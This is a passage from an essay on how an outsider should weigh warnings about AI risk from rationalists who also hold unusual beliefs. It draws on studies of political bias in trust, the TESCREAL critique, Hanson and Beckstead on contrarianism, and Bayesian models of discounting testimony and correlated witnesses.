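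A politician has to judge people as well as arguments, so he can reasonably consider what else they believe. But he can also choose whom to ask. In 2010, he would have found few people worried about AI who had no ties to the rationalists. Today he could ask Stuart Russell or Yoshua Bengio, so Yudkowsky's views on quantum mechanics would matter much less.

### How a true idea can get a bad name

Yudkowsky thinks people who judge ideas by their supporters will reject some true ones. He came to this view after a recorded conversation in which Scott Aaronson said he was bothered by "the air of satisfaction that often comes with" the many-worlds interpretation, not by the interpretation itself. Yudkowsky thought this was like refusing to call yourself an atheist because atheists are smug.

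He described the problem as a status catch-22. A new idea can sound strange even when good evidence supports it. Its first supporters will be the people who care least about fitting in. They will tend to state it bluntly, without the caution that might reassure prestigious doubters, and they will probably support other strange ideas too. People then associate the idea with arrogant oddballs, which gives anyone who cares about their reputation another reason to avoid it.

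This plausibly explains how a true idea could struggle, but a false idea would attract the same kind of early supporters. An outsider who notices that many of the first people to worry about AI also wanted to be frozen after death therefore learns less than she might think about whether the worry was justified, because she would expect to find such people either way.

One commenter replied that smug contrarians usually hold many contrarian beliefs, and suggested checking how often such people turn out to be right. He suspected it was far too seldom to justify the smugness, even among the very intelligent. Michael Vassar, who then ran the Singularity Institute, disagreed. He thought that contrarians of a century ago had done well if able contemporaries couldn't find holes in their arguments, though he admitted that this needed spelling out in detail. The catch-22 has also become weaker for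 AI risk, because Turing Award winners now worry about it too.

### Trusting people like yourself

Outsiders may also distrust rationalists merely for being different. *Epistemic spillovers* (Marks, Copland and colleagues, 2019) tested whether political agreement affects whom people trust on unrelated subjects.

American participants guessed whether coloured shapes were "blaps", a category the experimenters had made up. Between guesses, they agreed or disagreed with political statements. After each answer, they saw the response of one of four computer programs presented as other participants. Two of the programs agreed with the participant on 80% of the political statements, and two on only 20%. In each pair, one program classified 80% of the shapes correctly and the other 50%, no better than chance. Participants saw 20 shape guesses from each program and learned whether each was right.

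They then classified 120 new shapes. For each shape, they had to choose which of two programs' guesses to see. They believed they could earn a bonus by doing well. If they had no preference, they would have chosen each program 25% of the time.

| Program | Chosen, first experiment | Chosen, second experiment | Rated skill with shapes (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same politics, accurate | 33% | 33% | 75 and 72 |
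| Same politics, coin toss | 30% | 27% | 69 and 67 |
| Different politics, accurate | 24% | 23% | 63 and 62 |
| Different politics, coin toss | 13% | 18% | 56 and 58 |

Participants took accuracy into account but gave more weight to politics. In the first experiment, which 97 people completed, they consulted the like-minded coin-tosser more often than the accurate program with different politics. In the second, with 101 people, that difference was not statistically significant. In both experiments, however, participants rated the like-minded coin-tosser as better at judging shapes, by a statistically significant margin.

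The effect may be smaller among people in general. Marks and colleagues excluded 57 of 154 people from the first experiment and 85 of 186 from the second because those participants could not tell which programs were more like them. The researchers did not similarly test whether participants had noticed which programs were accurate, so those who remained may have been unusually attentive to politics.

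Later research found a similar bias on a real issue. Güngör, Ballantyne and Celniker (2026), in *Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople’s judgments of expertise*, asked 1,776 people how much they trusted the author of a best-selling book on abortion. Some read that the author had a medical degree and long research experience, and others that the author had an engineering degree and much less experience. Agreement with the author about abortion explained more than twice as much of the variation in trust as these qualifications did. Participants gave the engineer who agreed with them an average score of 5.05 and the medical researcher who disagreed 4.01. Pro-life and pro-choice participants were about equally biased. Yet a separate group, asked earlier what makes someone an expert, didn't rate political preferences as highly relevant.

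Elga would object to this way of judging experts, because the participants marked researchers down for their answer to the disputed question itself. The shape experiment is closer to the rationalists' case. Many-worlds may have slightly more to do with AI than voting ages do with blaps, but people evidently see a connection even where there is none. The same bias would lead rationalists to trust one another too much.

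One way to avoid judging people by how strange their beliefs seem is to also consider the beliefs you share with them. An atheist who trusts Yudkowsky less because of his views on cryonics should ask whether Yudkowsky's atheism ever raised that trust. If Yudkowsky's beliefs have only ever lowered it, the atheist is probably reacting to their strangeness.

### The TESCREAL critique

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher, made the best-known attempt to judge claims about AI by the wider beliefs of the people who make them. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. All are movements or philosophies concerned with improving humanity or its future, several of them through advanced technology, and Gebru and Torres treat them as one overlapping bundle with shared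 origins.

DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from the research institute that Gebru founded, asks how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any mental task, became a dominant goal of the field. Gebru and Torres argue that the ideals behind much of this effort go back to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. Jaiswal (2025), in a summary also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle* and written for readers interested in AI ethics, explains that Gebru and Torres distinguish two waves of eugenics. The earlier wave aimed to control who had children. The later one, which they say includes transhumanism, aimed to improve people with new technology.

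"The TESCREAL bundle: Eugenics and the promise of utopia through artificial general intelligence", a 2024 paper by Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres, argues that racist, sexist and ableist attitudes survive in the movement to build AGI. It claims that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the builders escape accountability. It recommends that researchers build systems for defined tasks, which people can test for safety, instead of a machine that is supposed to know everything.

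It is partly fair to judge someone's claims about AI by their other beliefs. Yudkowsky's institute set out to build the technology it later warned about, and people discussed immortality, superintelligence and extinction on the same few mailing lists and blogs. Outsiders can reasonably ask whether people shaped by such hopes are good judges of what AI can do.

Critics have mostly attacked the idea that the seven belong together. Ozy Brennan, writing in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, argued that Gebru and Torres treat quite different philosophies as a single movement and take thought experiments out of context. James Hughes, a left-wing transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh compared the theory to a conspiracy theory and complained that it lumps together people with incompatible principles. These critics are defending movements they sympathise with, but that doesn't make them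 wrong about how much the members of the supposed bundle disagree.

The disagreement matters because the bundle includes both people who expect AGI to bring utopia and people who expect it to kill everyone. Torres accepts this, and Torres's Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* traces AI's "boosters" and "doomers" to common origins. But if one side says that building AGI soon would probably end in catastrophe and the other denies it, they can't both be wrong, so their common origins can't be a reason to reject both.

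The most damaging version of the critique casts doubt on the belief that AI will soon be enormously powerful, which is shared by those who hope for superintelligence and those who fear it. People in either group who have looked forward to superintelligence since their teens might well expect it too soon. But AI has improved faster than nearly all forecasters expected, including those with no such background, so this version is less convincing than it would have been ten years ago.

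The eugenics charge is mainly about values. If it is correct, it is a strong reason not to let these people decide what AI is for, but it has little to do with whether engineers can keep a very capable machine under control. Gebru and Torres are fairly close to Yudkowsky on what to do next, since he also wants companies to stop trying to build AGI.

### Bad publicity and bad evidence

Members of the community have long worried that their oddness puts people off. The LessWrong user multifoliaterose, then a graduate student in mathematics, argued in *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010) that Yudkowsky was making human extinction more likely by saying things that listeners did not find credible. For example, Yudkowsky had said that if a meteorite hit him, Vassar would take responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety", and a colleague would have the job of recognising another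 Eliezer Yudkowsky if one showed up.

According to multifoliaterose, people who hear such a remark think less of everything the speaker supports. Most of the clever people he knew who had heard of Yudkowsky didn't find him credible, and he believed this had made them less willing to think about threats to humanity than if they had never heard of him. Others then avoided the subject so they wouldn't seem connected with it. He thought giving money to the Singularity Institute did more harm than good, and urged donors to hold back until its staff were more careful. Carl Shulman, another LessWrong user, thought the institute's overall effect on the cause was still positive. Vassar, as multifoliaterose understood him, believed people so easily put off were too irrational to be of much use.

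*Existential Risk and Public Relations* says that speakers without credibility do this damage whether or not their claims are valid, so none of this was about whether Yudkowsky was right. If he had never mentioned meteorites or cryonics, more mathematicians might have listened to him, but the danger from AI would have been the same.

A commenter on *Existential Risk and Public Relations* made a different complaint, writing that the institute's trouble was "not just a PR problem". The commenter thought the institute hadn't justified its claims well enough and was too cut off from professional science. People who study epidemics have to satisfy reviewers and funding agencies, and their public image is better because their work has survived criticism. This complaint does bear on whether the warnings are true, because nobody had tested the institute's arguments the way scientists normally test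 one another's.

Other commenters thought that hiding strange beliefs would make matters worse. One used to worry that Yudkowsky would waffle when interviewers asked about them, and was won over when he answered directly. Another had first read Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning and was impressed enough to consider the ideas about AI. When someone had earlier suggested that contrarians try to appear normal, Yudkowsky replied that he couldn't if he tried for a hundred years.

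His openness about subjects other than AI probably made him less persuasive, but it also gave outsiders more evidence for judging how he thinks.

The critic soon had the same trouble. In *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*, he admitted presenting his concerns so badly that some of the people he hoped to influence wouldn't take them seriously. In 2014 he added that his picture of the institute had been somewhat unrepresentative, though he still thought the concerns were legitimate.

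People can judge an organisation's claims separately from the organisation itself. In a conversation with the institute, the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) agreed with many of its "most controversial views", including that badly designed AI could threaten human survival. But GiveWell wasn't sure whether to tell the institute's existing donors to keep giving or to stop.

Recent coverage of AI gives readers different first impressions. In January 2025, Jaiswal introduced AGI to her readers through the ideologies of its supporters. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, one headline called him an "Anthropic researcher" and the people who backed him "top AI pioneers". Someone who first hears of AI risk from that headline will probably take it more seriously than someone who first hears of it alongside eugenics or cryonics, even if the argument is the same. The headline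 does give some evidence about what Coxon was in a position to know, since a person who trains AI models has seen things that most people haven't. But he could still be wrong about where the technology is heading.

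## How much should an outsider discount?

Someone's odd beliefs are a reason to give their word less weight, so an outsider can discount it by no more than the weight they first gave it. In the example below, a warning from one rationalist raises an outsider's estimate of AI risk from 10% to 13.4%. Learning that the same person holds an unlikely belief about something else lowers the estimate to 11.3%.

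### Hanson's rule

In *Contrarian Excuses*, which he wrote after an argument with Yudkowsky, Robin Hanson advises contrarians to offer outsiders some independent sign of their reliability. Without such a sign, he thinks, a neutral outsider should consider most contrarian views less probable than standard ones, though perhaps probable enough "to warrant further investigation".

Hanson thinks most contrarians prefer excuses. Some say that people laughed at Galileo too, which shows only that contrarians are sometimes right. Others list the experts' biases, although anyone could find at least as many among contrarians. Some boast that they have written more for their view than critics have written against it, or that few people who have studied the material disagree. Advocates can nearly always win by these standards, because critics lose patience sooner. If critics read everything and still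 disagree, advocates can write more and complain that nobody has read the new material.

For years rationalists could easily have dismissed critics by saying they hadn't studied the arguments about AI enough, since the people who knew those arguments best were mostly those who had accepted them. This problem matters less now because prominent AI researchers share the worry.

Hanson returned to the subject in *Why Be Contrarian?*, his review of the 2017 book in which Yudkowsky discussed the Bank of Japan. Yudkowsky thinks he can tell that he reasons unusually well, partly because he knows Bayes's theorem and has practised avoiding common biases. Hanson agrees that these could be signs of good judgment but complains that Yudkowsky offers no evidence that they are. To pick the right side in a dispute between experts, Yudkowsky would also need better judgment than those experts, not just better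 judgment than the general public. Hanson suspects that Yudkowsky really relies on the idea that he and his associates care more about truth than status, which people on most sides of most disputes believe about themselves.

Hanson writes in *What does it mean to be a contrarian?* that people who are eager to find mistakes in conventional wisdom, himself included, will probably overestimate how many there are.

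### The best case for a contrarian

In *Best Case Contrarians*, Hanson describes the situation in which dissent is easiest to justify. Across many topics, accuracy is highest at the median opinion and falls towards the extremes, so a contrarian needs some unusual feature that makes him an exception. Hanson imagines a salmon at the mouth of a river who suggests mating there instead of making the dangerous trip upstream, from which only a third return. The other salmon should suspect a weak swimmer who would fail the test. But a salmon might also suggest it because he:

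- can recognise a good mate in some other way
- sees more clearly than the others how much harm the custom does
- knows a good place to start an alternative
- has invested less in the custom, as the young have.

Working outside academia may have made it easier for early rationalists to warn about AI. Yudkowsky had no academic career to risk, whereas an AI researcher who called the field dangerous might have annoyed colleagues and funders. However, an outsider can't easily distinguish someone who works independently from someone who lacks the ability to succeed in academia. People whom universities would never have hired also have a motive to say that universities neglect the most important question in the world.

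Hanson thinks the best contrarians are better at noticing when a whole group is going wrong together and at judging when to leave it, but he doesn't claim that even they see the truth better in general. If the gain from success would be far larger than the loss from failure, their attempts can be sensible even though most should be expected to fail. This argument supports founding an institute to study AI risk more than it supports believing what its founders say.

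Similarly, Hanson's *Prefer Contrarian Questions* advises contrarians to disagree with academics about which questions deserve study, but to answer them with standard assumptions and methods. Academics favour fashionable topics and those that show off difficult methods, and Hanson finds that most people will admit this after some discussion. It is therefore much easier to show that a topic has too few researchers than that all its researchers are wrong. By this standard, the rationalists had good grounds for saying that somebody should study AI risk, but weaker grounds for any near-certainty about the answer.

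Hanson has also found a way to be contrarian and usually right. He looks for contradictory results in different fields and sides with the field more likely to be correct. Outsiders therefore have reason to trust a contrarian more when another field's consensus supports him than when he has only his own reasoning.

### Where to start

Hanson's rule shows outsiders which way to adjust but gives them no number to start from. In *Common sense as a prior*, Nick Beckstead proposes starting from what a broad coalition of trustworthy people would think. An outsider finds out what such people believe, works out what information they lack that the outsider has, and then asks what they would think if they had it.

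Beckstead wants you to choose these people by signs that many others would accept, such as success in science, business or any competitive field that rewards good predictions, because the people who impress you personally probably share your blind spots. As a rough guide, he suggests the top tenth of graduates from the most selective universities. These graduates would mostly defer to physicists about physics, but less to economists about economics and less still to philosophers about philosophy.

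He recommends testing an unusual view by trying to persuade such people of it, which is different from beating them in an argument. The world's cleverest creationist would easily beat an ordinary high school student in a debate about evolution, but the student should hardly change his mind, because he knows that other people could beat him whichever side he took. Outsiders who can't answer a rationalist's argument about AI are in a similar position, though they have no consensus to rely on comparable to the one on evolution.

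Beckstead thinks the members of LessWrong get their beliefs from "some pretty good people". He also considers it overwhelmingly likely that they share biases, and that the people most drawn to the forum are the most likely to have them. He suspects that trusted people would take the community more seriously if they knew more about it, but not seriously enough to justify high confidence in many of its stranger views.

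Yudkowsky pointed out in the comments that the choice of whom to trust can decide the answer. He would find it natural to ask physicists who accept many-worlds about AI, but someone else might say he was picking the gullible ones. Beckstead replied that selecting physicists this way would break Beckstead's own rules, because few people regard belief in many-worlds as a sign of trustworthiness. He added that people should choose their signs of trustworthiness in advance and stick to them.

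Wei Dai, another LessWrong user, gave an example in which trusted people would have been wrong. Several film studios chose the Blu-ray disc because of a copy-protection system that one analyst expected to last ten years. Hackers broke it about a month after the first discs that used it came out. Dai believed that most cryptographers privately thought such systems were hopeless, but the executives had no way to learn this because the consultants they asked had reasons to keep quiet or were overconfident. Beckstead accepted that his method would have failed there. It could also fail for AI if people inside the companies are more worried than they admit, as Jacob Coxon said they were when he resigned from Anthropic.

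Strong enough evidence can take you a long way from your starting point. Yudkowsky said he would be happy to start with a 40% chance that there is only one world and end below 1% after considering which theory is simpler. That shift requires a likelihood ratio of at least 66, so an outsider who accepts his starting point still has to decide whether an argument from simplicity can be that strong.

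### A model of the discount

Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that AI risk is real, a figure chosen only for illustration, and a rationalist tells you that it is. She may be discerning and accept 60% of true contrarian claims and 10% of false ones, or she may be indiscriminate and accept half of both. You think there is a 30% chance that she is discerning.

If AI risk is real, the chance that she would say so is

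(0.3 × 0.6) + (0.7 × 0.5) = 0.53

If it isn't, the chance is

(0.3 × 0.1) + (0.7 × 0.5) = 0.38

The likelihood ratio is 0.53 ÷ 0.38, or about 1.39. Multiplying your starting odds of 1 to 9 by that ratio gives a probability of 13.4%.

Now you learn that she also holds another contrarian belief, which you think is 15% likely to be true. A discerning person would accept it with probability

(0.15 × 0.6) + (0.85 × 0.1) = 0.175

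and an indiscriminate person would accept it with probability 0.5. The chance that she is discerning therefore falls to

(0.3 × 0.175) ÷ (0.3 × 0.175 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 13%

If you repeat the first calculation with 13% in place of 30%, the likelihood ratio of her warning is only 1.15, and your estimate of AI risk is 11.3%. Her warning now raises your estimate by less than half as much as it did before you took her other belief into account.

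Discounting her word can't remove more confidence than her word added. Even if she turned out to believe in Bigfoot, astrology and a flat Earth, and you became certain that she was indiscriminate in what she believed, your estimate would only return to 10%. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* covers the general case of sources who are "randomizers", whose reports leave your confidence unchanged because they are as likely to report something when it is false as when it is true.

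Your estimate should fall below 10% only if you think she does worse than chance at telling true contrarian claims from false ones. If someone accepts 20% of the true ones and 50% of the false ones, her agreement with the warning should lower your estimate to 4.3%. But few people are so reliably wrong, and a critic who treats a rationalist's fear of AI as evidence that AI is safe would have to show that the rationalist is one of them.

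*The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* describes two similar models by philosophers, one by Bovens and Hartmann and one by Olsson and Angere, in which an implausible claim makes you think the speaker is less reliable. Here too, because you thought AI risk unlikely, the warning alone lowers the chance that she is discerning from 30% to 11%.

Putting that 11% back into the calculation would be a mistake. The ratio of 1.39 already allows for the possibility that she said something unlikely because she is indiscriminate. If you lowered your trust because of the warning and then used the lower trust to weigh the same warning, you would get 11.1% instead of 13.4%. Adam Elga's rule against judging people by their views on the disputed question itself guards against this double counting.

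### Changing the numbers

The size of the discount depends on how likely you think the other belief is.

| Chance that the other belief is true | Chance that she is discerning | Likelihood ratio of her warning | Your estimate of AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 1.09 | 10.8% |
| 15% | 13% | 1.15 | 11.3% |
| 50% | 23% | 1.28 | 12.5% |
| 80% | 30% | 1.39 | 13.4% |
| 95% | 33% | 1.45 | 13.9% |

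When someone who warns about AI also holds an unorthodox belief, that belief makes you trust her more only if you think it is more than 80% likely to be true. A belief you give even odds, as the median LessWrong user gives many-worlds, still counts slightly against her, because a discerning person, being cautious, would accept such a belief only 35% of the time, while an indiscriminate person would accept it half the time.

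The 80% threshold follows from the assumption that indiscriminate people accept half of all the contrarian claims they meet, which is a lot. If they accept only a fifth, the threshold drops to 20%. The warning would then raise your estimate from 10% to 17.3%, and the belief you think 15% likely would lower it only to 16.6%. So the discount may be large or almost nothing, depending on how many contrarian claims indiscriminate people accept, and a critic who argues for a large discount should have some evidence that they accept many.

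The more you trusted her at first, the more your estimate falls when you learn of her other belief. If you had thought she was 70% likely to be discerning, her warning would have raised your estimate to 22.4%, and learning of her other belief would have lowered it to 15.9%.

You can also learn from the strange beliefs people reject. If she had considered and rejected the belief you think 15% likely, the chance that she is discerning would have risen from 30% to 41%, and your estimate to 15.3%. People who worry about AI but hold ordinary opinions about everything else are therefore especially useful witnesses.

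If she holds two such beliefs, each 15% likely, your estimate falls to 10.5%, provided she judged them separately. If she took both from the Sequences because she trusted Yudkowsky, she made only one decision, and it should count against her only once.

The model also assumes that whether the other belief is true has no bearing on whether AI risk is real. This is reasonable for beliefs about diet but less so for cryonics, because physicalism makes both cryonics and AI risk easier to accept. Someone who accepts both may simply be a consistent physicalist, in which case you would learn less about her judgment than the table implies.

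Your 15% estimate may be wrong. It matches the share of physicists who favoured many-worlds in *Nature*'s 2025 survey, but that share isn't the probability that many-worlds is true. If you chose a low number only because the belief sounds odd, the discount mostly reflects how little you know about the subject.

### How many witnesses is a community?

Many people in the community give the same warning, but they read the same essays, so their warnings can't be treated as independent evidence. If a hundred warnings were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 1.39, together they would make even someone who began at 10% practically certain of AI risk.

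In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed that a group of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. If *n* people's errors have an average correlation of *r*, the effective number of witnesses is

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

*The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) derives the effective number as follows. Suppose that each person's estimate has an error with variance *v*. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the average of *n* estimates has a variance of *v* ÷ *n*. If each pair of errors has a positive correlation *r*, they cancel less, and the variance is *v* × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) ÷ *n*. The effective number is how many independent people would give an equally precise average.

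For a hundred people with a correlation of 0.3, it is

100 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.3) ≈ 3.3

Ten people would count as 2.7 and a million as about 3.3, because the effective number can never exceed 1 ÷ *r*, where *r* is the correlation. If *r* is 1, any number of people count as one. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) derives the same 1 ÷ *r* limit for the combined weight of experts' probabilities.

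You can roughly combine this with the model of the discount by raising one person's likelihood ratio to the power of the effective number. A hundred people with a ratio of 1.39 each would have a combined ratio of about 3, which raises an estimate of 10% to 25%. If you learn that all of them hold the belief you think 15% likely, each person's ratio falls to 1.15 and your estimate falls from 25% to about 15%.

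Experts' opinions are often highly correlated. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, cite a study in which 13 managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages the magazine would sell to advertisers, with an average correlation of 0.60 between their forecasts. Other research found correlations of 0.82 to 0.96 for economic models and 0.84 to 0.97 for sports forecasts. Experts agree partly because they see the same data, have similar training and talk to one another. But good forecasters also agree because they are right, and the formula needs the correlation between their *errors*, which may be much lower.

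Nobody can measure that correlation for AI risk until somebody knows the right answer, so the 0.3 is a guess. The correlations in the LessWrong surveys don't help, because they are between different beliefs rather than between different people's errors. The true figure could be close to 1 for people who all got their view from the same essay.

Researchers can measure correlated errors when they know the right answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine AI models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and took the majority view of 100 human readers as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to only 2.2 independent judges. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong about 29 of those. If their errors had been independent, unanimous mistakes would have been extremely rare.

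The simulations in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) show how quickly the risk of unanimous error grows when advisers' errors are correlated. Fourteen independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time will all be wrong about once in 20 million questions. If the underlying variable that determines whether each adviser errs has a correlation of 0.2 between advisers, they will all be wrong about once in 2,000 questions, and at 0.5, about once in 66. So unanimity on LessWrong would be much weaker evidence than unanimity among the same number of independent people.

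However, the effective number doesn't determine how often a majority will be right, as *The Phases of Hierarchy* also explains. Suppose a hundred people are each right 60% of the time. On 30% of questions they all copy one person, and on the rest they think independently. The correlation between them is 0.3, so they count as about three witnesses. A majority of three independent people would be right 65% of the time, but a majority of these hundred would be right about 86% of the time, because it is almost always right on the questions where nobody copies. If you knew they had copied on the question you care about, you would count them as one person. So it is worth asking members how they came to their view of AI in particular, even if you already know they copy one another on other subjects.

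The formula also helps you choose whom to ask next. Broomell and Budescu describe Robin Hogarth's finding that a new adviser adds more by making the group less alike than by being the most accurate person available. After listening to three rationalists, you would probably learn more from a moderately well-informed person outside the community than from a fourth rationalist, even a brilliant one.

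### An order of steps

The discount should come last, because several kinds of evidence can make it smaller or unnecessary.

1. Check the argument as far as you can, as Yudkowsky prefers to do in *The Correct Contrarian Cluster*. Most people can judge whether companies have strong incentives to build powerful AI, for example, but not how hard it is to give such a system the right goals.

2. For the parts you can't judge, look for experts who reached their view independently of the community. Notice how strongly the others disagree, too. In *Is my view contrarian?*, Muehlhauser quotes Holden Karnofsky, who worries if most smart people think he is "bonkers" about something, or if people who reason as he does and have studied it more think he is wrong. He worries less if smart people merely think he is mistaken, or if his harshest critics belong to a dysfunctional field with a bad record.

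3. Count each common source once. If five people learned the argument from Yudkowsky and none of them has checked it, you have heard from Yudkowsky. If your starting estimate came from a survey of AI researchers, you have already counted those researchers and shouldn't add their opinions again.

4. Use forecasts that have come due, but only for the premises they test, which so far mostly concern how fast AI would improve.

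5. Apply the discount to whatever testimony you still rely on. By this stage you may be relying on rationalists for only one or two premises, or for none, in which case it doesn't matter what they think about cryonics.

People who start by discounting what rationalists say may never consider their evidence, like the mistrustful agents in a simulation by Weatherall and O'Connor. When mistrust was mild enough that every agent still had some influence on every other, the whole group eventually agreed. An outsider can likewise give a rationalist's opinion little weight and still read the experiment the rationalist cites.

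### When a small probability is enough

It can make sense to act on a danger even if you think it's unlikely, as people do when they insure their houses against fire. A precaution is worth taking if the probability of the danger, multiplied by the loss the precaution would prevent, is greater than its cost.

Suppose a precaution would prevent a loss of $100. If it costs $5, it is worth taking whether you put the chance of that loss at 13.4% or 11.3%, and if it costs $20, it isn't worth taking at either figure. The rationalist's strange belief changes your decision only if the precaution costs between $11.30 and $13.40.

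Studying a danger can be worthwhile even when the precaution against it isn't. Suppose that before deciding on the precaution that costs 20, you could spend 1 to find out whether the danger is real. If the probability of danger is 11.3%, you would probably learn that it isn't. But if it is, you would take the precaution and come out 80 ahead, so the study is worth about 9 (0.113 × 80). The study would be worthwhile down to a probability of 1.25%. Real research on AI risk is unlikely to be so conclusive, which raises that threshold, and it is useful only if it finishes while people can still act.

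This reasoning becomes unreliable when the imagined loss is enormous and the probability is little more than a guess. A stranger could use it to justify demanding your savings, just by describing a big enough disaster. For AI risk, an outsider can at least base the probability on surveys of researchers and on arguments that people have examined for years.

Beckstead thinks his advice is weakest where you could gain a lot and lose little by ignoring conventional wisdom, and would find out fairly soon whether you were right. He suggests making a few such bets even if you can't persuade trusted people that you are on the right track. AI safety research offers a large gain for modest resources, although it might take decades to learn whether it was necessary. Stopping AI development for a generation would mean giving up far more if the warnings were wrong, so justifying it requires a higher probability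 that they are right.

Someone who respects the consensus can also bet less against it, rather than not bet at all. Econlib's *How confident should you be* quotes a passage on how investors might do this with the Kelly criterion, a formula for what fraction of your money to stake. At even odds, that fraction is twice your probability of winning, minus one. If your own research gives you a 70% chance, you would stake 40% of your money. If you think the crowd is as likely to be right as you are, and it puts the chance at 50%, your estimate becomes 60% and your stake falls to 20%.

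A commenter on *Prefer Contrarian Questions* pointed out that you can rationally bet on something you don't expect to happen. If the market gives an event a 1% chance and you have good reason to give it 10%, you should buy, even though you will probably lose.
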